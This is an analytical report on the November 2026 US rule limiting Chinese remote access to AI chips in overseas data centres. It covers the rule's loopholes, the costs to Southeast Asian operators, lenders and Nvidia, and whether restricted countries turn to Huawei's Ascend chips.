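The same chips can recommend videos in the afternoon and train a language model overnight. An operator that rents out whole servers usually can't see what they are computing, and power readings would look much the same in both cases. The operator could ask customers to describe their work, limit what they may run, or examine their software, though many customers would refuse to have their software examined. Some uses are also borderline, such as a shopping assistant that recommends shoes but can write computer code if asked.

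**Existing services.** Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they will "face future export restrictions". The deadline is less than a month after BIS stops taking comments on the rule. Because operators must have the licence by then, one that applies promptly could still miss the deadline if officials are slow.

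### Finding out who the customer is

The duty to investigate who owns a customer is easy to meet for a well-known company such as Alibaba, whose headquarters location is public knowledge.

Suppose instead that Lion Compute, a two-month-old Singaporean company, asks to rent 1,500 GB300s. Its only shareholder is a company in the British Virgin Islands. Singapore's company register records the shareholder but not the shareholder's owners, so the operator has to ask Lion Compute who they are and then look for signs that the answer is false. It could check who pays the bills, where the engineers log in from, and why such a new company needs a cluster that costs tens of millions of dollars.

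Lion Compute could also be an honest reseller. It might rent out the 1,500 chips to ten customers, one of which rents 300 to a laboratory in Shenzhen. The rule covers indirect access, so this exceeds the limit, but the operator has no contract with the laboratory and may never have heard of it. Operators could require their customers to disclose any resale and to check their own customers in the same way, but each company would still rely on its customers to tell the truth.

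A start-up founded in Beijing can also complicate the headquarters test by moving its headquarters and parent company to Singapore while its founders and most of its staff stay behind. It is then a Singaporean company on paper. BIS could argue that the real headquarters never moved, but a data centre's sales team can't easily settle that question before signing a contract.

These checks are more practical than chasing smuggled chips in one respect. A smuggler needs a seller only once, but a rental customer has to keep paying, logging in and using the network, so an operator that was deceived at first can still notice and cut the customer off. It has good reason to do this if it wants to keep buying American chips, but much less if it already has all the chips it needs.

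### Splitting the work between sites

The threshold applies to a data centre or a group of linked ones, not to everything a customer rents worldwide. The examples below assume that the customer is Chinese and the operator knows it.

| Arrangement | Total H100s | Licence? |
|---|---|---|
| 700 at one site | 700 | No |
| 800 at one site | 800 | Yes |
| 400 at each of two linked sites | 800 | Yes |
| 700 at each of ten unlinked sites | 7,000 | Apparently not |
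| 5,000 at one site, for recommending videos | 5,000 | No |

The fourth arrangement is the main weakness. If ten different companies own the sites, none of them can see how much the customer rents from the other nine, even though the sites together provide more than nine times the threshold.

The customer would have trouble using all 7,000 chips for one large training run. Such runs normally need very fast connections between chips, and connecting the ten sites to work as a unit would probably count as linking them. The technical obstacle is shrinking, because methods such as Google DeepMind's DiLoCo let distant clusters train a model together while exchanging data only occasionally. A shared training run might still count as linking, but the operators would have to notice it.

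Much of an AI developer's work doesn't need a single large cluster, though. The developer can run experiments, generate training data, or answer users' questions on smaller clusters at separate sites. The rule therefore obstructs the largest training runs much more than it obstructs this work.

It is less clear how to count several customers at one site. BIS's summary refers to computing power for "companies" based in the embargoed countries, while its explanation refers to access for "an entity". If ten unrelated Chinese customers each rent 100 H100s, the site is above the threshold on the first reading and well below it on the second. A cautious operator will add the customers' computing power together, since the threshold is for "aggregate" TPP. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves these customers from the rest.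 It also lists the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key issues for public comments.

### What a customer can do below the limit

TPP measures how fast chips can work, not how much work they do, so a customer that stays below the limit can use its 758 H100s day and night for years.

At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would take nearly 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the scale of GPT-4's training run, and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. So nobody is likely to train a leading 2026 model from scratch at a single site below the limit.

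A company could train smaller models on rented chips. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of H800 time. The H800 does the arithmetic used in training as fast as the H100, so 758 H100s could repeat the run in about five months. Ten unlinked sites of that size could do ten such runs at once.

Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training it. If a model performs 80 billion operations to produce each token (a word or part of one), and the chips achieve a tenth of their peak 8-bit speed, 758 H100s would produce nearly two million tokens a second. That is enough for about 37,000 AI agents working at 50 tokens a second each. BIS says it wants to restrict computing power that companies can use for "training or running" advanced models. The threshold restricts training fairly well, but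 a Chinese company could still run a good model for many users or agents from a single small site.

BIS could lower the threshold, but then operators would have to investigate many more customers. If the threshold were 1.2 million TPP, a cloud provider would need a licence to rent 80 H100s to a Chinese-owned hospital group for analysing scans. A better change would be to count a customer's use across all sites. Operators would have to report their large customers to BIS, which could then add up each customer's use, because no single operator can see the total.

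### Were the earlier rentals lawful?

Morrison Foerster says that BIS's new rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that were already serving Chinese customers. If serving those customers was illegal, operators could face large penalties for contracts they signed years ago.

The operators' best argument is that BIS told them renting was allowed, in opinions issued in 2009 and 2014. BIS didn't add a general restriction on remote access until November 2026. It calls the new control a "logical extension" of the existing ones, which implies that the old rules didn't cover these services.

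Since 2023, BIS has required a licence for chips that are "for" a company based in an arms-embargoed country. If a Malaysian operator bought 5,000 H100s because ByteDance had agreed to rent all of them for five years, BIS could argue that the chips were for ByteDance from the start, whoever owned them on paper. That argument is much weaker for an ordinary cloud company that bought chips for general use and later rented some to a Chinese customer.

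Guidance on sales to Chinese subsidiaries made the legal position harder to judge in May 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the guidance did not require "bona fide operators" of data centres to stop using their chips if they otherwise complied with BIS regulations. This applied only "until further notice", and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that BIS didn't define a bona fide operator. An operator with Chinese customers could reasonably have read the passage as permission to continue, but a prosecutor could reply that an operator who bought chips on a Chinese company's behalf was never bona fide.

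On the evidence so far, ordinary rentals before November 2026 were probably lawful, but data centres built for a single Chinese customer could be challenged. The 90-day clause seems to reflect this uncertainty. Under it, operators risk restrictions on future exports, which BIS can impose without first proving that the earlier service was illegal.

### Reactions and the Remote Access Security Act

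Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China." According to AsiaOne, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance haven't decided how much of their spending to move, because they don't yet know how aggressively the United States will enforce the rule. Waiting to find out is sensible, given how few inspectors BIS has.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule "an important step" and welcomed it as a way to close loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

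Some outside commentators noted that, unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This could matter in practice because BIS's staff will have to interpret terms, such as "linked", that they did not choose.

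The Remote Access Security Act would go further than the rule by letting BIS regulate remote access itself under the Export Control Reform Act. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law by mid-November. Chinese companies then feared that the scandal surrounding Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, would give the bill new momentum, according to Bot Mutiny. The act isn't among the three chip measures in the annual defence bill that Congress took up in December.

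The act could still be useful now that the rule is in force. BIS's rule applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so it doesn't seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia from an operator that bought them there. The act would give BIS authority over remote access, so BIS could regulate that service too. It would also be harder to undo, because a later administration can withdraw a rule by itself but needs Congress to repeal a law. However, the act would not help an operator find out who owns Lion Compute.

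## What do tiered controls cost exporters and the countries they restrict?

So far, the November 2026 rule has most clearly hurt companies that build data centres in Southeast Asia. Some can't get the chips or loans they had arranged, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, expects its revenue to keep growing. By early December the rule had been in force for less than three weeks, so most of the larger losses people describe are still predictions.

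### Forecasts for the 2025 framework

CSIS expected Malaysia to lose the most from the 2025 framework, based on SemiAnalysis's figures on planned data centres. Malaysia had 100 megawatts of capacity in 2023 and was on course for about 3,500 by 2027, nearly half of it for Nvidia's most advanced chips.

Half of 3,500 megawatts would run about 700,000 GB300s at 2.5 kilowatts each. The basic national cap allowed 13,200, which would use 33 megawatts. A national validated end user with its full 2027 quota could have used another 211 megawatts. Filling the planned space would have taken about eight such operators, or American cloud companies willing to install their own chips there.

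Older chips would have been a poor substitute because developers were building liquid-cooled racks with up to 130 kilowatts of power each. Older chips don't need that much power or cooling, so an operator that installed them would have struggled to recover the extra cost of the racks.

Delay alone would also have been expensive, because developers borrow much of the cost of a data centre and count on customers moving in quickly. A developer that had borrowed $500 million at 8% to put up a building would pay $20 million in interest during a six-month wait for validated status, with no rent coming in.

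Oracle, the American software and cloud company, had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia. CSIS thought this would probably exceed the framework's limit, which allowed a company to place no more than 7% of its computing power in any one middle-tier country. If Oracle's computing power was proportional to its spending, it would have needed about $93 billion of similar infrastructure worldwide to stay within the limit. Oracle executive Ken Glueck published three increasingly heated blog posts about the rule between December 2024 and February 2025. Oracle had a commercial interest in opposing the rule, but these figures support its complaint.

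CSIS ranked India second among the losers, with about 3,000 megawatts planned. The conglomerate Reliance alone had announced a campus of that size, costing $20–30 billion. In Brazil, the developer Scala had proposed an "AI City" costing more than $90 billion, next to an idle substation that could supply 3,000 megawatts.

CSIS expected Australia to gain the most, because it was in the top tier and could take projects that Malaysia lost. Australia also had about 3,000 megawatts planned, plenty of energy, and three large operators that mainly build for cloud companies.

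Nobody can check these forecasts, because BIS never enforced the framework. Malaysia's data centres kept growing without the caps, but nobody knows how much they would have grown with them. The forecasts also rely on announced plans, and developers announce many projects they never build. Scala, for example, still needed financial backing for AI City, so it would be wrong to say the framework would have cost Brazil $90 billion.

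### Southeast Asia since November 2026

The November rule affected deliveries within days. Nvidia told the server makers Dell and Super Micro to hold shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026). These sales are delayed, and Nvidia will lose them only if the buyers give up waiting or can't get licences.

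Malaysia has the most investment at stake. *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country approved RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) of data centre and cloud projects in the first nine months of 2026, 35.2% of all the investment it approved. *US AI Chip Curbs Put Thailand's 750-Billion-Baht Data Centre Pipeline* (Thailand Business News, 2026) puts Thailand's data centre pipeline at 750 billion baht, or more than US$20 billion. These totals include projects that American companies can continue without a licence, so they greatly overstate the likely loss.

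Singapore has fewer data centres to lose. It stopped approving new ones in 2019 because they used so much electricity, and has since allowed only modest growth. The experts in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) worry about damage to reputations as well as to the region's AI plans. Singapore is a financial and trading centre, so its reputation may matter more to it than its data centres.

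**Dependence on Chinese customers.** No public data show how much of Southeast Asia's data centre capacity serves Chinese companies. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) estimates that 32% of live capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is in data centres with known Chinese owners or tenants. In Malaysia and Thailand, the share is more than 45%. If every unidentified tenant were also Chinese, the four-country share would rise to 63%.

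The share that needs a licence could be lower or higher than 32%. A Chinese-owned data centre may have other customers, and some Chinese tenants run social media or online shops, whose recommender systems the rule exempts. But the estimate leaves out any Chinese customers among the unidentified tenants. The wide gap between 32% and 63% is a good reason not to treat either figure as a forecast of lost business.

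Chinese companies lose too, as BIS intended. Garcia Herrero cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that computing power rented abroad is 23% of China's total in 2026, and adds that about two thirds of that demand is in Southeast Asia. If both figures are right, roughly 15% of China's computing power is in the region. The rule would not remove all of it, since customers could still rent below the threshold or through a licensed operator.

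**Lenders.** Data centres in Southeast Asia rely heavily on bank loans. In the United States, the companies that use data centres built 48% of live capacity themselves, and can pay for it from profits or by selling bonds. In Southeast Asia, such companies built only 16%, and separate operators own the rest and rent out space. Banks have made $48 billion of syndicated loans (loans shared among several lenders) to the region's data centres since 2023.

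A bank lends against the rent it expects a data centre to earn, so it has to consider whether the chips will arrive and whether customers may use them. Zankore is an Indonesian company that plans to buy Nvidia chips and rent them out. AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters report, says its lenders are asking whether it can lawfully import the chips and what happens if the US government delays, refuses or withdraws a licence. Zankore signed for a loan of up to $3.1 billion in September and hasn't drawn any of it. One of Zankore's lenders is Natixis, the French bank that published Garcia Herrero's loan figures.

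*US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (The News International, 2026) lists three more troubled loans without giving its sources. *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed Malaysian unit following US chip curbs* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that DayOne, one of the region's largest operators, is ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, a Malaysian unit of Megaspeed. *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) adds that Speedmatrix rented 18 megawatts of capacity and that DayOne has paused its plans to sell shares to the public.

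| Company | What has reportedly happened | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Zankore, Indonesia | Lenders have stalled on sharing out a $3.1 billion loan | BIS refuses a licence and the banks cancel |
| Bridge Data Centres, Malaysia | Banks have delayed a $6.6 billion loan | ByteDance leaves |
| Digital Halo, Malaysia | At least one bank declined a $372 million loan | Alibaba leaves |
| GMI Cloud, Thailand | A credit fund stepped back from a $300 million loan | A site meant for Tencent gets no chips |
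| DayOne, Malaysia | It is ending an 18-megawatt tenancy | The space stays empty |

Zankore and Bridge face delays, while Digital Halo and GMI Cloud have each lost a possible lender but may find others. DayOne is the only company in the table that is definitely losing a tenant, because BIS blacklisted Speedmatrix, a measure separate from the licence requirement for Malaysia. The 18 megawatts are small compared with the 415 that CSIS expected DayOne to add by 2026.

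Some of the possible losers are American. The investment firm Bain Capital owns Bridge, and American private equity firms own four of the ten largest operators in the region. All of them are considering a sale, according to Garcia Herrero, and buyers may now offer less.

Manoj Purush, of the law firm Reed Smith, told Reuters that banks may require borrowers to show a US licence before they can draw money to buy chips. An operator that loses a major customer would still have to pay interest and the bills for reserved electricity and construction work. Nvidia has offered guarantees to some customers, which could limit the banks' risk but would leave Nvidia with part of any loss.

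Bankers told Reuters they were being careful but not leaving the market. AsiaOne cites figures showing data centre borrowers in Asia Pacific raised $36.9 billion between January and 2 December, 45% more than in 2025. But nearly all of that period came before the rule, and lenders take months to agree a large loan, so the total can't show whether lending has fallen since.

An unnamed former manager of a Malaysian project gave the most pessimistic forecast, telling Mustaffa that up to half of signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen". The manager also said that operators reserve far more electricity than they need because the possible profit outweighs the penalty for not using it. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that the country's 117 data centres had a maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, nearly seven times what CSIS had projected for 2027. Much of that is probably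 power reserved for data centres that have not been built, and losing it would cost Malaysia much less than losing a working data centre.

The Bank of Thailand is more optimistic and expects a limited impact on Thailand if certain conditions hold, according to Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026). It gave that view on the day the rule took effect, before it could see how lenders would react.

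### The cost of compliance

Much of the work that licences require is the same for a small order as for a large one. Suppose legal advice, ownership checks and an application cost a buyer $200,000. That adds 4% to the price of 200 H100s at $25,000 each, but only 0.04% to the price of 20,000. The 2025 framework also favoured large companies. A company that wanted worldwide approval had to meet 19 separate requirements, and CSIS noted that the large cloud companies already did much of this routinely.

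Tiered controls also create uncertainty. One executive told the Financial Times that there was no guidance on how to apply for the new licences. Without that guidance, even a law-abiding operator can't tell a bank when its chips will arrive.

If an operator separates the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest, as Morrison Foerster suggests, it can't use idle chips in one pool to meet a surge in demand in the other. It then has to buy more chips or turn customers away.

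Rules for sales to China also impose costs. For example, the January 2026 policy requires a laboratory review of every shipment, according to the Federal Register. That expense is harder to absorb for a distributor with a small order than for Nvidia, which can spread it over a large one.

The November rule also affects companies that design chips, even if they never buy any from Nvidia. Chip factories must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip for data centres unless the designer has approved status or enough evidence shows otherwise. The Bureau of Industry and Security has now given designers in countries that need a licence fewer ways to overcome that presumption. A Singaporean company that designs a processor for cars may therefore find it harder to get TSMC to make it, even though nobody would use the chip to train a language model.

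### Where the projects go

Under the 2025 framework, an American cloud company that reached its limit in Malaysia could have built in Australia instead. Relocating helps less under the November 2026 rule because its limit on serving Chinese customers applies everywhere. A data centre in Sydney would need the same licence to serve ByteDance as one in Johor.

Lenders are already asking whether PaleBlueDot, a California-based company, needs a licence for a site in South Korea that would serve the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. The exemption for recommender systems might cover the site, but only if Xiaohongshu used the chips to choose what its users see. Garcia Herrero adds that deals in Japan are under review and that the rule could apply to ByteDance's data centres in Finland.

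Customers from elsewhere can move more easily. A Japanese cloud company needs a licence to install chips in Malaysia but not in India. India could therefore gain from the 2026 rule, although CSIS expected it to be a major loser under the 2025 rule. Brazil is worse off than its competitors under both rules. Moving will take time because a new site needs land, electricity and construction, and there isn't yet evidence of a large shift.

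Southeast Asia may also lose an advantage that is hard to replace. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) describes the region as a place where American computing power could meet Chinese demand. A Malaysian operator that has to choose between American chips and Chinese customers is in much the same position as an operator in Australia, which has always been a safer choice for American companies.

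### A larger role for American cloud companies

The November 2026 rule exempts American-headquartered buyers in the five newly listed countries. A Thai data centre owner with empty space therefore has good reason to rent it to Microsoft or Amazon, which can fill it immediately, rather than to a local company that may wait months for permission. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) warns that the rule could favour American cloud companies and raise costs for other operators.

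CSIS predicted the same effect in 2025, expecting owners with loan payments due on empty buildings to rent to whichever American or allied companies had worldwide approval. Once local businesses had moved their data and software to an American cloud, switching suppliers would be expensive because they would have to move the data back, retrain staff and rebuild applications.

If this happens, the host country still gets the construction work and sells the electricity, and its businesses can rent good computing power nearby. But the profit on the chips goes abroad, and a foreign company decides who can use them and at what price. How much this matters depends on competition. Three American companies competing for Thai customers might well charge less than one protected local operator.

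It is too early to tell whether American companies are taking over the space. Garcia Herrero lists this among the signs to watch, along with cancelled leases, rental prices and Malaysia's server imports.

The effect comes from the exemption, so a different design could avoid it. The March 2026 draft would have held American cloud companies to the same licence requirements abroad as their foreign competitors, according to Capacity's *Washington* (2026). BIS could also extend the November exemption to German, Japanese and South Korean companies, which would give data centre owners more tenants to choose from.

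### What studies and company accounts show about exporters

Share prices are a quick but rough measure of what investors expect a control to cost. Nvidia's and AMD's shares fell about 2% on news of the March 2026 draft. But shares in chip companies often move that much for other reasons, and nobody knew whether BIS would adopt the draft.

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a more careful study of earlier controls, looked at American companies whose Chinese customers had become subject to export controls. Around the announcements, the suppliers' shares fell about 2.5% more than market movements would explain. The suppliers lost an average of $857 million each in market value, or about $130 billion in total. Their borrowing, profits and employment also fell, and the study found no sign that they replaced the lost customers with American or allied ones.

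These results show that export controls can be costly for the exporting country. But the study covers suppliers in many industries, and most of those suppliers didn't have other customers waiting to buy the same product. It also concerns controls on particular Chinese companies, so its 2.5% isn't a good estimate of what a cap on Malaysia would cost Nvidia.

Nvidia's accounts contain a clearer example. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for that market. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for H20 stock and purchase commitments, and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth. Nvidia was campaigning against the restrictions at the time, but false statements in its accounts can bring legal penalties.

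Chipmakers also argue that lost sales leave them with less to spend on research. This is a serious concern for a company with thin profits, but it hardly applies to Nvidia at the moment. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion and operating expenses, including research, of $9.2 billion, and it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. It could lose several billion dollars of sales without having to cut its research budget, though it might still choose to.

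### When chips are sold out

A refused sale costs a chipmaker little if another customer is waiting for the same chip. The number of sales it loses is

lost sales = min(S, D) − min(S, D − R)

where S is the number of chips it can supply, D is the number that all customers would buy at the current price, and R is the number of those orders that the government refuses. "Min" means the smaller of the two numbers. The figures below are invented.

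| Market | Supply | Orders | Refused | Sales lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe shortage | 1,000,000 | 1,300,000 | 200,000 | 0 |
| Mild shortage | 1,000,000 | 1,100,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Surplus | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |

A shortage fully offsets an exporter's lost sales only if the unfilled orders from other customers are at least as large as the refused ones, and those customers want the same product. A GB300 that can't be sold to Johor can be sold to a buyer in Texas who has the electricity and space for it. But the H20 had few buyers outside China, because most companies elsewhere could buy something better.

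US policy is already based on the assumption that chips are scarce, since the January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) protects factory capacity for American customers from sales to China. If a sale to China would take a chip from an American buyer, the chipmaker can sell that chip to the American when the sale to China is refused.

Nvidia's recent results fit this argument. Its revenue in the October quarter was 103% higher than a year earlier. On 17 November, the day after BIS released the new rule, Nvidia forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, more than Wall Street expected (The Straits Times, *Nvidia delivers strong results as investors weigh post-Huang future*, 2026). This suggests that Nvidia didn't expect the rule to cost it much. But Nvidia had reason to sound optimistic to investors after losing its chief executive, and the forecast came before news that it had paused deliveries.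 Southeast Asia may also account for too little of its sales for a loss there to show.

The argument is weaker over several years. Chipmakers reserve factory capacity according to the demand they expect, so if they expect to lose customers in Southeast Asia, they may have fewer chips made. Shortages also end, and a customer that has found another supplier by then may not come back.

Companies that have already bought chips can lose money even during a shortage. A Malaysian operator can't easily ship its servers to Texas, but it can rent them to customers there over a network. The fall in B300 rental prices after the rule came out suggests that some Asian operators are renting to such customers for less than they used to charge. The operators have already paid Nvidia for the chips, so they and their lenders bear the loss.

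A chip shortage makes the refusal of an export licence worse for a restricted country. Nvidia can sell the chips to a buyer in Texas for the same amount, but the data centre in Johor, Malaysia, stays empty. If the Malaysian buyer gets a licence six months later, it may have to rejoin the queue while still paying interest on its building. In a surplus, Nvidia would lose the sale for those six months, but the buyer could get its chips as soon as the licence arrived, probably at a lower price.

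## Do restricted countries turn to Chinese chips or make their own?

A data centre owner in Johor who can't get Nvidia chips can wait for a licence, rent the space to an American company, or look for another supplier. The obvious alternative is Huawei, the Chinese company that makes Ascend AI chips. Huawei has pursued customers in Asia, Africa and Latin America, but it doesn't have enough chips for its customers in China, and as of early December 2026 the foreign government projects linked to it were still plans or bids.

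### How restrictions could help Huawei

Suppose BIS refuses a Malaysian company a licence for 10,000 H100s, and the company buys Huawei's Ascend chips instead. Huawei can spend the revenue on designing better chips. The Malaysian company's engineers find Ascend's faults and adapt their software to it, which makes it easier for the next buyer, a Thai company, to switch. Once both buyers have trained staff and written software for Ascend, they have little reason to return to Nvidia when licences become easier to get.

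When countries switch to Chinese chips, the United States also loses influence over how they use them. It can cut off an operator's supply of Nvidia chips if the operator rents too many of them to Tencent or refuses an inspection, but that threat matters much less to an operator that has moved to Huawei.

Restrictions can drive away even buyers who still have access, because they see that the US government could change the terms. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

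Governments had a more recent reminder in June 2026, when the Commerce Department told the American AI developer Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It restored international access to the more widely used model on 1 July.

China offers the best evidence that restrictions help Huawei. Huawei's head, Eric Xu, says its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Huawei has an interest in making this claim, and it admits that figures for Nvidia's share are hard to collect. But US controls have certainly kept the best chips from Nvidia, its strongest competitor, out of a huge market. A middle-tier country with a cap, by contrast, can still buy those chips, so Huawei has to compete for its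 orders.

### How many chips can China spare?

In early 2025 CSIS cited a SemiAnalysis projection that China would produce 1.8 million Ascend 910B and 910C chips by the end of the year. American companies would install 14.3 million chips in the United States, most of them much more powerful. CSIS concluded that Huawei couldn't replace Nvidia abroad in the short term because China would serve its own companies first.

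That forecast has held up well. There seems to be no reliable public total for Chinese output in 2026, but prices and orders point to a severe shortage. In August the 910C was sold out in China, and domestic chips still couldn't fully replace Nvidia's H200 (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*). The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei raised the price of a newer chip, the 950DT, by 60%. One customer, DeepSeek, plans to install at least 160,000 of them at a single site in Inner Mongolia. In September Huawei shelved the global rollout of its AI chips because Chinese demand exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

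Huawei can't easily fix this by spending more. US-led controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. They have also cut Chinese chipmakers off from the latest AI memory made by SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Huawei now designs its own memory for the Ascend 950 but has said little about how much it can produce.

Huawei's chip shortage weakens the argument that restrictions on Malaysia would fund the company's progress. If Chinese buyers would take every chip Huawei makes, sending one to Malaysia leaves one fewer for a company such as DeepSeek, and the number of chips sold stays the same. Foreign orders could still push up prices, but extra revenue helps Huawei much less while shortages of chipmaking machines and memory limit its production. The argument would be much stronger if Huawei could get enough of both.

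**Performance.** TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Huawei* compares a Huawei system of 384 Ascend 910C chips with the GB200 NVL72, an Nvidia system of 72 B200 chips. Huawei's is 1.7 times as fast and has 3.6 times as much high-bandwidth memory, but uses nearly four times the power. The speed of one 910C relative to one Nvidia chip is therefore

1.7 × 72 ÷ 384 ≈ 0.32

A B200 has about 36,000 TPP, so a 910C has about 11,500. That is nearly three quarters of an H100's TPP and about a fifth of a GB300's. Huawei's hardware also uses about 2.3 times as much electricity for the same work.

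Huawei plans to launch its next two chips, the 960DT and 960PR, in the first and third quarters of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 970 and 980 should follow in 2028 and 2029, according to AP's *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026). Huawei says each generation will double the computing power of the last. If it manages this every year, and the best American chips double every 1.9 years, as CSIS assumed for chips in general, Huawei would take about five years to close a fivefold gap. But Huawei may not meet these targets, and it would also have to make the new chips in large numbers.

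In the meantime it connects more chips together. One of its clusters links 15,488, and it says it will soon be able to link 100,000. Larger clusters can make up for slow chips if the buyer has plenty of electricity, but they use up scarce chips faster.

Developers write most AI programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and moving them to Huawei's Ascend chips takes time and skilled engineers. In early 2025, CSIS cited a count by the research group Epoch AI in which only two of 263 AI models with known hardware had used Ascend chips.

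Developers depend on CUDA most for training. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek still largely train their models on Nvidia chips, but use more domestic chips to run the finished models. Once somebody has adapted a model to run on Ascend chips, other users can copy that work. Huawei also planned to publish the code of CANN, its counterpart to CUDA, by the end of 2025, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei unveils three-year AI chip roadmap as Nvidia faces setbacks in China* (2025). A ministry that only wants to run a published model could therefore switch from Nvidia much more easily than a company that wants to train a new one.

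### What Huawei has sold abroad

Malaysia is the most important case so far. In September 2026 its government was leaning towards Huawei for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project to give the country more control over its data, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government was considering the 910C chip and hadn't signed anything. A deal would have made Malaysia's the first government outside China to openly choose Chinese AI chips over American ones.

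Malaysian buyers didn't need a US licence for Nvidia chips at the time, so a licence refusal can't explain the government's interest in Huawei. The 2025 framework's basic national cap of 50,000 wouldn't have limited the purchase either, because at $25,000 each, the whole budget would buy fewer than 20,000 H100s. The government may have wanted a better price or protection against future restrictions. CSIS had predicted that some countries would look for alternatives simply because they expected trouble later.

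In late October the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, to ask for a role for American companies in Malaysia's AI project. Bloomberg's *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (2026) reports that Malaysia is now preparing two separate systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese. By pressing Malaysia, the US won part of the project but didn't keep Chinese technology out. Three weeks after the call, the November 2026 rule made it harder for Malaysia to buy American chips.

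Huawei is also competing to build an AI data centre for Egypt's government, and the Trump administration has been working on a counter-bid, according to Сизов (2026, *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*). In June a Huawei executive said the company was considering using Ascend chips in Latin America (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

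The UAE and Saudi Arabia have instead moved closer to the United States. The UAE agreed to the removal of Huawei equipment as part of its deal for American chips, and Saudi Arabia's Humain has aligned itself with American rules. Unlike most middle-tier countries, both are rich enough to offer Washington a great deal in return.

| Customer | What Huawei has offered or discussed | Latest reported status |
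|---|---|---|
| Malaysia's government | 910C chips for a national AI project | Malaysia is preparing a Chinese system alongside an American one |
| Egypt's government | An AI data centre | Competing bids |
| Latin America | Ascend chips in the region | Under consideration |
| Overseas cloud customers | Rented Ascend 950 computing power | On sale since 30 November 2026 |

Of these options, only renting Ascend 950 computing from Huawei Cloud is available now. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) gives no figures for chips or customers. Renting out computing suits a company that is short of chips, because the company keeps the hardware and can give the capacity to a Chinese customer when a foreign contract ends. A country could also start to depend on Huawei without importing any chips, so counting only shipments will understate Huawei's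 progress.

### Making chips at home or sharing them

CSIS thought some middle-tier countries might take a "Third Way" between the United States and China. They would build a modest supply of their own chips, such as specialised processors for a few industrial tasks or chips based on RISC-V, a design standard that anyone can use for free.

A country that designs its own chip still needs a manufacturer. If TSMC makes the chip with American tools, the foreign direct product rule can cover it just as it covers Nvidia's chips. Under the 2025 framework, a shipment of home-designed chips, each above 4,800 TPP, would have counted towards the national cap if it needed a licence. Chips below the thresholds would not have counted, but the country would have needed more than three of them to match one H100.

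In 2026 there is little sign of countries developing an alternative to American and Chinese technology. Woodward and Rogoyski compared AI programmes in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, the EU, India, Japan and Kenya. The programmes mostly fund data centres and local-language models, and all still depend on foreign technology. In the Center for a New American Security's Sovereign AI Index, which they cite, about 70% of national AI projects involve a foreign partner, usually an American one. But BIS never enforced the framework's caps, so the countries that CSIS expected to move away from American technology never had to comply with them.

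Countries can also share computing power. Ten countries with caps of 50,000 H100s each would have had 500,000 between them, but they couldn't have put them all in one place, because the cap applied to the country where the chips were. They would have had to connect ten sites over a network. That works for running models, and one country could use another's chips when they are idle at night, but it is much less suitable for a single large training run.

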